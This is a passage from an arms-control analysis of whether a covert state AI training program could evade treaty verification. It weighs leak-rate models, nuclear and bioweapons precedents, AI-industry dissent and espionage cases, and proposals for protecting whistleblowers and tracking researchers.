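The original paper contained a mathematical mistake. Within days, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that some of Grimes's curves showed the cumulative chance of exposure falling over time. This is impossible, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Grimes had used a formula for a constant number of conspirators in cases where the number was shrinking.

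In one of these cases, 5,000 people know a secret, that number halves every ten years, and p is 0.000005. The probability of exposure on Grimes's original curve peaked at 12 percent after 14 years and then declined. Adding up the person-years correctly gives 20 percent after 14 years and a gradual rise toward 30 percent. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. Grimes's main results stood because he had calculated them for a constant number of people.

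The correction did not fix a second problem. Grimes calculates the probability of at least one leak in a year, 1 − (1 − p)^n, and then treats it as the average number of leaks per year. The two are almost equal when leaks are rare. But a probability can't exceed 1, so his formula never gives more than one expected leak a year, however many people are involved. By his formula, even a conspiracy involving everyone on Earth would need three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. The times he gives for his largest conspiracies are all between 3.15 and 3.70 years.

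The answer therefore depends on the unit of time. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) used the same lowest rate but counted time in weeks. He found that a conspiracy of 2.1 million telecommunications workers would reach a 95 percent probability of exposure in 20 weeks. If he had counted in years, his formula would have given about three years. The formula 1 − exp(−npt) gives about 18 weeks whichever unit is used.

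For a program with a few hundred informed staff, this problem matters only if the defection rate is high. With 300 people, two years and a rate of 0.01, Grimes's formula gives 85 percent, while the simpler one gives more than 99 percent.

### Whom to count, and which secrets

The three headcounts are a bigger weakness than the algebra. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) objects that the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. For Tuskegee, Grimes used recent staffing figures for the whole Public Health Service because he had no historical ones. He acknowledged that both headcounts were probably much too high and said he chose them to keep p low.

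Those choices were reasonable for his purpose, but they make his rate misleading for a covert AI program. If 300 people knew about PRISM rather than 30,000, the rate per informed person was about 0.0004, a hundred times his estimate. Multiplying a rate per employee by the number of informed staff therefore understates the risk, because the rate and the headcount have to refer to the same kind of people.

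It isn't always obvious who those people are. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst all discovered wrongdoing by others. Hagen replies that they still worked inside the institutions concerned, so Grimes could fairly count them as insiders. But then n should include everyone well placed to discover the secret, such as a system administrator with access to the relevant files, and that number is very hard to estimate.

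Hagen points out that Grimes also chose only secrets that had come out, which pushes his estimate of p upward. If, for each of the three exposed secrets, nine others of the same size and duration had stayed hidden, the true rate would be roughly a tenth of what the exposed cases suggest. Grimes accepts that this bias may exist but thinks his inflated headcounts more than offset it. He may be right about PRISM, where the headcount could be too high by a factor of 100 or more. The FBI case is harder to judge, because his figure of 500 was the approximate size of the forensic staff.

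Robbins also objects that a rate of a few in a million can't describe human beings, because people gossip. The objection holds for leaks, but Grimes was estimating how often a person's leak exposes the whole secret. He blurred the difference himself by assuming that any leak would expose the secret.

### Leaks and spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project's security records allow a rough estimate of how often people leak. From September 1943 onward, agents investigated the project's recorded leaks, which numbered more than 1,500, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If all of these occurred in the two years before Hiroshima, when the project employed at most about 130,000 people, there were 1,500 leaks in 260,000 person-years, or about 0.006 per person per year.

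This is about 1,400 times Grimes's lowest rate. Both calculations divide by an entire workforce, but they count different events. The Manhattan figure includes every careless remark that agents heard about and some disclosures by outsiders, while Grimes counted one exposure per scandal. If the Manhattan Project's 260,000 person-years had produced one exposure instead of 1,500 leaks, the rate would be about 0.000004, almost exactly his lowest estimate.

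Neither figure is a good defection rate for informed staff. A better one for the Manhattan Project would divide the number of people known to have given the Soviet Union useful information by the number who understood the project. The known spies are Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, McNutt and Nunn May. Five spies among 1,000 to 5,000 informed staff over about three years gives a rate between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 600 per year. The rate would be higher if some spies remain unknown.

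| Basis for the rate | People counted | Rate per person per year | Chance of at least one event with 300 people in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Grimes) | All NSA staff | 0.0000041 | 0.2% |
| Tuskegee (Grimes) | All Public Health Service officers | 0.0000042 | 0.3% |
| FBI forensics (Grimes) | All forensic staff | 0.000245 | 14% |
| Manhattan Project, five known Soviet sources | Informed staff | 0.0003 to 0.0017 | 18% to 63% |
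| Manhattan Project, recorded leaks | All workers | 0.006 | 97%, but for a leak rather than exposure |

The Manhattan Project's spy rate is probably high for a secret program, because it hired in a hurry and its main spies were helping a wartime ally. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons network, kept its secret much better. If a tenth of its staff understood its purpose, those people had worked about 45,000 person-years before Pasechnik defected. At the Manhattan Project's rate, 15 to 75 people would have exposed the program by then.

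The public record therefore suggests that defection rates in those two programs differed by a factor of 15 to 75. Any unknown sources inside Biopreparat would narrow the gap. Even so, differences in how states treat and watch their staff could cancel much of the 83-fold advantage in the worked example.

Tielman de Waal believed that nobody at South Africa's Armscor talked, and the formula also makes this less surprising. The company had perhaps 150 informed staff on average over 14 years, or about 2,000 person-years. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of exposing the program, the chance that nobody would was 82 percent. At 1 in 1,000, it was still 14 percent. Even if de Waal was right, his staff's silence is evidence against a high defection rate but not against premise 1.

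### When a few people carry most of the risk

Real workers differ in what they know and how much they want to reveal it. The formula still holds, because its exponent is the sum of everyone's individual rates, but these differences change what a state gains by reducing its staff.

Suppose an AI program has 300 informed staff. Three are angry or frightened and have an annual rate of 1 in 100, while the other 297 each have a rate of 1 in 100,000. The average rate is about 1 in 9,000, and the chance of exposure over two years is 6.4 percent. Dismissing 200 of the ordinary staff would lower that chance only to 6.0 percent. Replacing the three risky people with ordinary ones would lower it to 0.6 percent, with no change in headcount.

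Differences in knowledge have a similar effect. According to Baker and colleagues, one challenge for whistleblower programs is that employees may not have enough information to report signs of a violation. An engineer who has seen one suspicious invoice adds much less risk of exposure than a manager who knows where every chip is. A state that removed 200 such engineers would greatly reduce its count of informed staff but leave the risk almost unchanged.

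A small program may also be able to vet its staff more closely. In the example, if extra checks caught two of the three risky people and ordinary staff replaced them, the chance of exposure would fall from 6.4 to 2.6 percent, a much larger drop than the dismissals would produce.

How carefully a state can choose its staff depends on how many candidates it has for each job, and a small program doesn't necessarily have more per job than a large one. A state that needs 300 AI engineers and can find only 400 with the right skills has to accept three out of every four, whereas one that needs 5,000 plant workers can draw on a labor force of millions and reject anyone who seems unreliable.

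### When people influence one another

The formula treats each person's decision as independent. But people in the same program share managers, pay, fears and news, so they may all be loyal or all be restless at the same time. Grimes acknowledged that he had left out individuals' motives and interactions, and suggested that simulations of individual people might capture them.

Suppose instead that nine programs out of ten in the example are well run, with a defection rate of 0.00001, and the tenth is badly run, with a rate of 0.00091. The average is still 0.0001. If staff defected independently at that average rate, the larger program would have a 99 percent chance of exposure and the smaller one 6 percent. If staff in the same program share its conditions, the chances fall to 45 percent and 5 percent.

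Shared conditions help the large program more because its risk was already near the maximum. In a badly run program, exposure is almost certain even without the extra disloyalty, so most of that disloyalty makes no difference. Even with 5,000 people, a well-run program has a 61 percent chance of keeping the secret for ten years. The smaller program still has an advantage, but it is less than half as large in percentage points.

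Influence can also make security measures backfire. Grimes considered a conspiracy that quickly gets rid of its own members and thought this would panic the rest. In one version, he let each remaining member's rate of leaking rise as fast as the membership fell, so total risk stayed about the same as if nobody had left. Dimona's attempts to move Vanunu to less sensitive work may have been a milder case.

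### Staff who leave

Former staff who know the secret add person-years too, and they may find it easier to travel or talk to a journalist. If a program keeps 300 informed staff but replaces 60 of them each year, it has 600 informed former staff after ten years. Over the decade, these former staff add about 3,000 person-years, as many as current staff. At a rate of 0.0001 per person-year, including them raises the chance of exposure from 26 to 45 percent.

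Over two years, the same turnover adds only 120 person-years to 600, which raises the chance of exposure from 5.8 to 6.9 percent. A short program therefore has an advantage beyond running for fewer years, because it has less time to accumulate former staff. It keeps that advantage only if the secret can safely come out when the program ends.

A state could also train one model with a fixed group and hire nobody afterwards. Ross points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments about how hard it is to keep large secrets don't rule out small conspiracies that never need new members. Death and old age would eventually reduce the number who knew, but this would hardly matter over the few years in which a secret AI model is likely to be useful.

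### Disclosures that nobody receives or believes

The defection rate is the rate at which an informed person discloses something, multiplied by the share of disclosures that reach somebody who believes them and so lead to exposure. At the Manhattan Project's leak rate, 300 people would produce about 3.5 leaks in two years. The program would have a 29 percent chance of exposure if one leak in ten led to exposure, and a 3 percent chance if one in 100 did.

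Grimes's own cases include disclosures that had little effect. Doctors published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals, as Hagen notes, but the study continued for decades. Between 1992 and 1997, Whitehurst wrote his superiors several hundred letters about the FBI's tests, and they ignored him. Baker and colleagues warn that a state running a covert AI program could also block or alter what a whistleblower sends, which is one reason Scher proposes secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret projects.

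An inspector who has heard false reports before may want a second witness, but waiting for one makes small programs harder to catch. At a disclosure rate of 1 in 1,000, the program with 300 people has a 45 percent chance of at least one disclosure in two years, but only a 12 percent chance of two or more. The program with 5,000 people is almost certain to produce dozens in ten years. An inspector who always waited for a second report would catch the large program but miss nearly three-quarters of the small ones that somebody had reported.

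## Whether AI staff are more likely to talk than nuclear staff

Premise 4 holds that an AI worker is no more likely than a nuclear worker to expose a covert program. The argument depends on this premise more in some comparisons than in others. Against a weapons program with 5,000 informed staff for ten years, an AI program with 300 for two years keeps some advantage unless its staff are 83 times as likely to talk. But Armscor's informed staff spent only about 2,000 person-years on South Africa's bombs, so an AI program would lose its advantage over Armscor if its staff were a little over three times as likely to talk. Staff of the Manhattan Project and Biopreparat seem to have differed by more than that in how likely they were to talk.

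### Jobs, friends and papers abroad

An AI engineer can find work in another country much more easily than a bomb designer can. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says in ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that American companies are offering salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. An AI engineer who defects therefore gives up less than a bomb designer would. A foreign intelligence officer could also pose as a recruiter with little suspicion, much as the CIA did when it telephoned Chang Hsien-yi at Oak Ridge. But the same demand also lets an unhappy engineer take another job and say nothing.

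Many AI researchers have also studied or worked abroad and still have friends there. Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* mentions reports that more Chinese-origin researchers are returning to China, including Song Yuhang, an AI chip researcher who trained at Oxford. Nuclear programs had such people too. Taiwan, for example, sent its future weapons staff to Tennessee. A state also may not need AI researchers with foreign ties. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers they traced had never left China to study or work.

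AI researchers are used to publishing their work, so outsiders may notice when they stop. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, which he took as a sign of a secret bomb project. He could infer this without a leak from anyone in the project. This clue would be weaker in AI today, because leading companies already keep much of their research to themselves and a researcher who stops publishing may have joined one of them.

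### Fear and dissent inside AI companies

Some AI researchers believe their work endangers everyone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. A bomb designer can hope nobody will use the bomb, or that it will fall on somebody else, but a researcher who fears losing control of AI may think a secret training run threatens his own children even if his government means well.

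But the statement is poor evidence of willingness to defy an employer. It calls for the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development, not for anyone to slow down now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories. Another signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea. The signatories were also still working for the companies whose technology worried them.

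Manhattan Project scientists also had grave doubts, but they kept the secret. In July 1945, 70 of them signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms of surrender. They sent it through official channels, and the public still learned of the bomb from Truman. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left Los Alamos in late 1944 because he no longer saw a reason to build the bomb, agreed not to tell his colleagues why.

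Far fewer AI employees have criticized their companies against the companies' wishes. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter demanding the right to warn the public about AI risks. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, had resigned the month before and complained publicly that the company put new products ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI that spring and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result.

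David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety staff, quit in late September 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Both he and Leike criticized how a company made decisions, and they could do so without revealing the existence of a hidden project.

A dispute at OpenAI a few days later is closer to the kind of disclosure that would expose a covert program. The company fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organization. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI denied firing them for raising concerns and said the breach went beyond what they had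 admitted.

Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that the three researchers also deny being the source of a press article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, so if they are telling the truth, someone else talked.

Dissent in open companies is weak evidence about vetted staff in a closed state program. An OpenAI researcher who speaks out risks a job and some shares, and can easily reach a journalist, a lawyer or a safety organization. A worker in a covert program may risk prison and have no one outside to contact. OpenAI also did not select its researchers for their willingness to hide a treaty violation. The dissent does show that some people with the necessary skills take the dangers seriously, and a state with few qualified candidates might have to hire some of these people.

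### Insiders who took secrets for other reasons

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent about a year copying confidential files about the chips and software in the company's data centers for training AI. Prosecutors said he copied more than 500 files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. During this time a young Chinese company offered him a job as its chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in China. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting it, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look like he was at the office.

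A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that, when Ding copied the files, he knew or intended that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. The judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison on the seven remaining counts, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

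Ding wanted to build a business, not to expose wrongdoing, so his case is weak evidence about whistleblowers. It is more relevant to recruited sources, because an engineer who will take files for a company might also take them for a foreign government that pays well.

A more recent case suggests that companies are getting better at catching such people, or at least sometimes catch them quickly. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. He has not stood trial, and prosecutors didn't say in the criminal complaint what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI said it had found no sign that he had taken source code or model files.

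According to AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to study the device and trace it to an employee, Alfozan, who had planted it a few days earlier. AI systems might therefore make it cheaper for a covert program to watch its staff. But cameras had already recorded Alfozan near the conference room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use the room, and the company found the device only on September 30.

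### Loyalty, punishment and travel limits

The states most likely to run a covert AI program would have more control over their staff than Google or OpenAI does. They could pay a few hundred people very well and monitor each of them. Patriotism would also discourage defection, because a researcher who thinks an AI treaty exists to hold his country back will probably regard disclosing a violation as treason. Political conviction can also work against the state, as it did with Fuchs and Hall, but a state that asks recruits about their politics has some chance of excluding such people.

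An insider in China can face much harsher punishment than Ding's. In 2016 Chinese state television reported that a court had sentenced Huang Yu, a computer technician, to death for selling more than 150,000 classified documents to a foreign intelligence service between 2002 and 2011. His case is evidence that this risk doesn't deter everyone, since he kept selling documents for years.

China has recently begun to limit its AI researchers' travel as well. Some leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek must now get official approval before going abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. Previously, some AI engineers only had to report their travel plans. Nuclear scientists and managers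 of state companies have faced such restrictions for years.

By September, the rule also required spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules that took effect on September 15 allow exit bans on people who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". Under the same rules, citizens who break the law abroad may have to stay in China for six months to three years after they return, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

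These limits put leading Chinese AI researchers in a position more like that of nuclear scientists. They probably lower the defection rate, because all five confirmed insiders in the nuclear and biological cases had contact with foreigners before or when they talked. A defector may also not want to leave family behind (Chang left Taiwan with his), so a researcher whose family can't travel without permission has a strong reason to come home, whether or not officials intended that effect.

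Bloomberg's report suggests that travel limits may lead engineers with global ambitions to go abroad earlier in their careers, before the government considers them important enough to restrict. Those who stay would then be more committed on average, but they would also have more former classmates in other countries. Bloomberg learned about the limits from people who asked for anonymity because the subject was sensitive, so some people in or close to the Chinese system were still willing to talk to a foreign news agency.

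### The secret chip-machine project in Shenzhen

China's attempt to copy the world's most advanced chipmaking machine is a useful recent test of how well a closed state can keep a technology project secret. The machine uses extreme ultraviolet light to etch tiny circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it commercially, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. In December 2025, Reuters revealed in *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips.

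Former ASML engineers built the prototype. About 100 recent graduates worked on reverse-engineering components, and Huawei coordinated a wider effort involving thousands of engineers across China. The Chinese government had been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

The project took unusual steps to hide its staff. One engineer received an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus, and once inside he recognized former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. The false names could hide these engineers from outsiders and younger workers, but hardly from one another, because so few people have their skills. A camera filmed each graduate's desk to document the work on components. Huawei employees on chip teams often slept on site during the week, and those with more sensitive tasks had limited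 phone access. Huawei isolated the teams so that none knew what the others were working on.

The story still reached the press within a year of the prototype's completion. Reuters relied mainly on two people who knew about the project, and other sources confirmed parts of their account. The sources revealed the city, the origin of the engineers, the state of the machine and the official goal of producing working chips by 2028. As recently as April 2025, ASML's chief executive had said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

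Recruitment also gave outsiders some clues. Two ASML employees in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. A covert AI program that tried to hire experienced engineers from abroad would create similar witnesses, and it would have no control over those who turned down the offer.

We can roughly estimate the defection rate in Shenzhen if both of Reuters' main sources were informed staff, which the article doesn't establish. If between 200 and 2,000 people understood the project over six years, two disclosures in 1,200 to 12,000 person-years would give a rate between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 600 per person per year. The range for the Manhattan Project's known spies was 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 600. At the Shenzhen rate, an AI program with 300 informed staff for two years would have a 10 to 63 percent chance of at least one such disclosure.

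This estimate relies on guessed headcounts. It is also biased upward, since the project became public only because somebody talked. The sources may have thought that talking would do little harm, because no treaty banned the machine and China had announced that it wanted to make its own chips. Staff hiding a treaty violation might be more afraid to talk, or might feel more obliged to.

Even so, nothing in the Shenzhen case suggests that engineers in a closed technology project are 83 times as likely to talk as nuclear staff. Premise 4 is therefore accurate enough for a comparison with a very large weapons program. A threefold difference would matter in a comparison with Armscor, and the evidence is too imprecise to show whether there is one.

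### Staff who see nothing wrong

AI workers may have less reason to talk than nuclear workers because the violation looks like ordinary work. Most people have strong feelings about nuclear weapons, but an engineer on a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations may have done the same job legally a year earlier. If he later learns that the treaty limit was 10^25, he may consider the violation a technicality or a matter for lawyers and diplomats.

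Colleagues who believe their government declared the run have even less reason to talk, since people rarely blow the whistle on something they think is legal. This lowers the average rate of whistleblowing across the program, but not the rate among informed staff.

But staff who don't know that their project is illegal are more likely to talk carelessly. An engineer who believes his work is lawful has less reason to hide its size from a former colleague, and might mention the number of chips in a job application. A strict secrecy rule would discourage this, but it would also make him wonder why a lawful project needed one. Managers could make staff more careful by telling them the truth instead of a cover story, but that would create potential whistleblowers.

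### What an AI insider could prove

An insider who talks still has to convince people. Vanunu's photographs included mock-up bomb components, which a civilian plant has no use for. Photographs of a covert AI data center would show racks of chips like those in a legal one, so an AI insider would depend mostly on digital files. These are easy to copy in bulk, as Ding's case shows, but a government can claim they are fake.

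The most compact evidence would be the settings for a training run, from which an inspector could estimate the total number of operations. But the settings prove very little by themselves, because anyone could make them up.

Logs are harder to invent. They record the speed of the chips, the progress of the training and every interruption, often over months, and an inspector can check whether the figures are consistent. Even at their full rated speed, 20,000 H100s need about two months to perform 10^26 operations, so a log that shows them finishing in one month must be false. This check catches only careless forgers, because any competent engineer can do the same arithmetic and an AI system could probably fill in thousands of plausible entries. Vanunu's flow rates were more convincing because hardly anyone outside such a plant would have known what they should be.

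The trained model is much better evidence, because nobody can fake its abilities. An inspector can run it and compare it with the models that states have declared. The file may also be small enough to carry on a memory stick. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the model is that easy to carry out, a program would presumably guard it more closely than anything else.

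A model file doesn't show who trained the model, where or when. The accused government could say that a company had trained it before the treaty took effect, or that the supposed whistleblower had stolen it from another country. The intermediate copies that developers regularly save during training would help rebut some of these claims. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors verify declared training runs by repeating short stretches of them. With two successive copies, the training code and the data used between them, an inspector could check whether training turns the first copy into the second. A match would be strong evidence that the training took place, but not of where.

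Some of the people most willing to talk might refuse to take a model file, because a researcher who wants to expose a program for its dangerous model would have to copy that model and give it to a newspaper, an inspector or a rival state. Vanunu could expose Israel's nuclear program with photographs, which did not give anyone a bomb.

The data center's location could be more useful to an inspector than any file. An insider can reveal the address without documents, and the inspector can check it against satellite images and electricity records before deciding whether to believe the rest of the insider's account. A government can claim that a log is forged, but it would need time to remove 20,000 chips from a building, and the power lines and cooling equipment would still be there.

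## Using insiders to verify an AI agreement

An insider who knows the address of a hidden data center still has to report it to someone who can act on it. Vanunu had to find a newspaper, and Pasechnik waited for a business trip to Paris. An AI treaty could give insiders an official contact and protect them after they report. These measures are part of personnel-based verification, which checks compliance through whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work.

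### Three proposals from nuclear disarmament

*Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), an early study edited by Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, proposed "inspection by the people", under which citizens would report secret weapons work to an international inspectorate. Melman assumed that secret production on a useful scale would involve many people, so only a small fraction of them would have to talk. In an opinion poll for the study, most respondents said they would report such work. The poll did not cover the Soviet Union, where reporting would have been most dangerous.

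Lewis Bohn, an American arms control analyst, suggested around 1960 that inspectors look for knowledge instead of weapons. Even if a government hides its bombs in a cave, some of its officials must know about the program. Inspectors would question officials and scientists, perhaps with lie detectors. This approach works even if only a handful of people know the secret, as long as inspectors can tell when those people are lying.

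In the early 1990s Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had left Los Alamos and agreed not to tell his colleagues why, proposed "societal verification", in which national laws would make it every citizen's right and duty to report treaty violations. Scientists would also watch for colleagues who changed jobs without explanation or stopped publishing. Rotblat assumed that a bomb program would require trained specialists whose colleagues would notice their absence, but he did not need to assume that its workforce would be huge.

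A small AI program would weaken Melman's proposal the most. If one person in 1,000 is willing to report, a program with 38 informed staff (the low estimate above) probably employs nobody who would. It would weaken Bohn's proposal the least, because even a program run almost entirely by AI systems would need officials to authorize it.

### What a treaty could offer whistleblowers

Three of the six verification methods that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people. The other three rely on security features in AI chips or on devices attached to them, and a determined state could probably get around those three methods until researchers solve several technical problems. Whistleblower programs are simpler and could start much sooner. But Baker and colleagues consider the programs' effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices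 are.

Scher and colleagues included detailed whistleblower rules in Article X of their draft agreement. The article would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who in good faith provide credible information about a violation, such as concealed chips or a false declaration. It would also protect their relatives and close associates. Governments could not dismiss or imprison these people for reporting, and secrecy contracts could not prevent them from doing so. Other countries would offer them and their families asylum, travel documents and help leaving their country.

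Governments have long offered asylum to people with secrets. Scher and colleagues point to a 1949 American law that lets the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and to a 1992 law that set aside up to 750 visas for former Soviet scientists. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, has no rules protecting informants from their own governments.

A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The accused country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search anyone who left, so nobody could remove 20,000 chips unnoticed.

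But the inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. It could also reject individual inspectors, because both the accuser and the accused have to approve the team. A report could still have consequences, because the draft allows countries with credible evidence to respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

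Article X has another weakness that could endanger whistleblowers. It requires the treaty's inspectorate to keep their identities confidential, but also to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. A Chinese engineer who reported a Chinese project would have to trust the inspectorate to withhold his name. Even without the name, officials might identify the author of a detailed report if only 38 people knew enough to write it.

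Scher suggests giving whistleblowers strong incentives as well as protection. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty inspectorate would need another source of money, because a government caught hiding a data center might never pay a fine. The reward would also have to be large to matter to engineers who can earn millions.

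Scher and colleagues warn that payment could also make the treaty harder to negotiate, because governments may see it as bribing their citizens to betray them. Payment would also attract people with invented stories, as the prospect of asylum may have attracted Curveball.

An easier measure is for national leaders to declare publicly that secret AI work is a serious offense even when a superior orders it. Scher cites CIA Director James Schlesinger, who in 1973 ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter and received hundreds of pages in response. A leader who had approved a covert program could make such a declaration dishonestly, but managers would then find it harder to persuade staff that the work was legal.

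### Interviews and lie detectors

In a closed state, a worker who asks to see an inspector reveals himself as a possible informant. Baker and colleagues consider regular contact between staff and inspectors as one way to protect whistleblowers. If every engineer at a site meets an inspector four times a year, an engineer with something to report can do so at a routine meeting, without drawing suspicion by asking for one.

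This works only if the engineer can talk privately. Scher and colleagues would let a researcher's home government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors. That is a reasonable protection for an innocent researcher, but it could put an official of the offending state in the room. Inspectors also can't have regular contact with staff at a site they don't know exists, so regular contact would help mainly with hidden training runs in declared data centers and with staff who divide their time between declared and covert work.

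Interviews are more likely to reveal a secret program if more of the people inspectors question know about it. Suppose a country has 2,000 frontier AI researchers and inspectors interview 200 of them at random. If each informed researcher has a 5 percent chance of revealing the program when interviewed, the inspectors have about a 63 percent chance of detecting a program with 200 informed researchers, but only a 12 percent chance if the program has 25. Premise 1 therefore applies to interviews as well as to voluntary disclosure.

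Reliable lie detection would make a small program much easier to catch, but polygraphs aren't reliable enough. Scher notes that the CIA and NSA require polygraph tests for all personnel, although scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. In 2003, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people.

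An AI inspectorate might get more useful results, because informed staff could be a larger share of the people it tests. If 200 of the 2,000 researchers belonged to a covert program, a test of the same accuracy would flag 160 of them and about 290 others, so more than a third of those flagged would be in the program. That would justify a second interview, which is roughly how Scher thinks inspectors could use weak signals. However, a state could coach its staff to pass the test or keep them off the interview list.

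### Tracking the researchers

Inspectors could also look for a covert program by tracking the people able to run one. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows inspectors to monitor the jobs of researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones. The number of people to track depends on how broadly inspectors define this group. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many researchers matter.

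Scher and colleagues based their estimate of 5,000 on the contributor lists for six models, which contain 2,708 names, and allowed for companies that publish no such lists. Three of the models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, are Chinese and account for 544 of the names. A covert Chinese program that recruited only from those three teams would take nearly half of their members if it needed 250 researchers, as in the middle estimate above, and foreign colleagues would notice their absence. If it needed 25, it would take less than 5 percent.

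Ordinary turnover could easily hide the smaller loss, since a far larger share of the contributors to South Korea's A.X K1 were missing from the next model's contributor list. A treaty that halted frontier research would increase turnover much further by putting many researchers out of work at once. Scher and colleagues suggest the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, as a precedent for handling this problem. Inspectors can track a researcher with a known employer more easily than one who is looking for work.

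A state could avoid these absences by using people inspectors were not tracking, as the Shenzhen chip project did when it hired about 100 recent graduates. It could also have experienced researchers do the covert work at their usual jobs. To counter this, the draft would place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations, where they might notice that a team works more hours than its official project requires.

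Flyorov used a similar method before he wrote to Stalin. He searched foreign journals for reactions to his discovery that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, and found none. He knew which physicists should have responded, so he recognized their silence as unusual. But he could not infer where the project was or how far it had got, and Soviet intelligence had already received reports of atomic bomb research from Britain.

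The same inference would be much weaker under a ban on frontier AI research, because researchers who obeyed the ban would also stop publishing. It would be stronger under a treaty that kept research public. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has proposed that AI companies make their research ideas fully transparent, in which case a researcher who stopped publishing would stand out.

Intelligence agencies can combine missing names with other evidence. Scher lists intercepted communications, payments for chips or new staff, and conversations with people close to the researchers. He also proposes sting operations, in which officials pretend to recruit for a covert project or to buy chips for one. Publicity about a few stings might make people wary of real offers. This would work less well against a government recruiting its own citizens at home, where foreign agents can't easily run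 stings.

### How long a covert project would have to stay hidden

The AI Futures Project has estimated how many chips a covert project could keep, as part of its plan for a treaty between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on July 9 that the plan would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains the estimate in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would find 98.5 percent of existing chips, because giant data centers are hard to hide and manufacturers' customer records lead to most of the rest. They would then move the chips to sites both could inspect.

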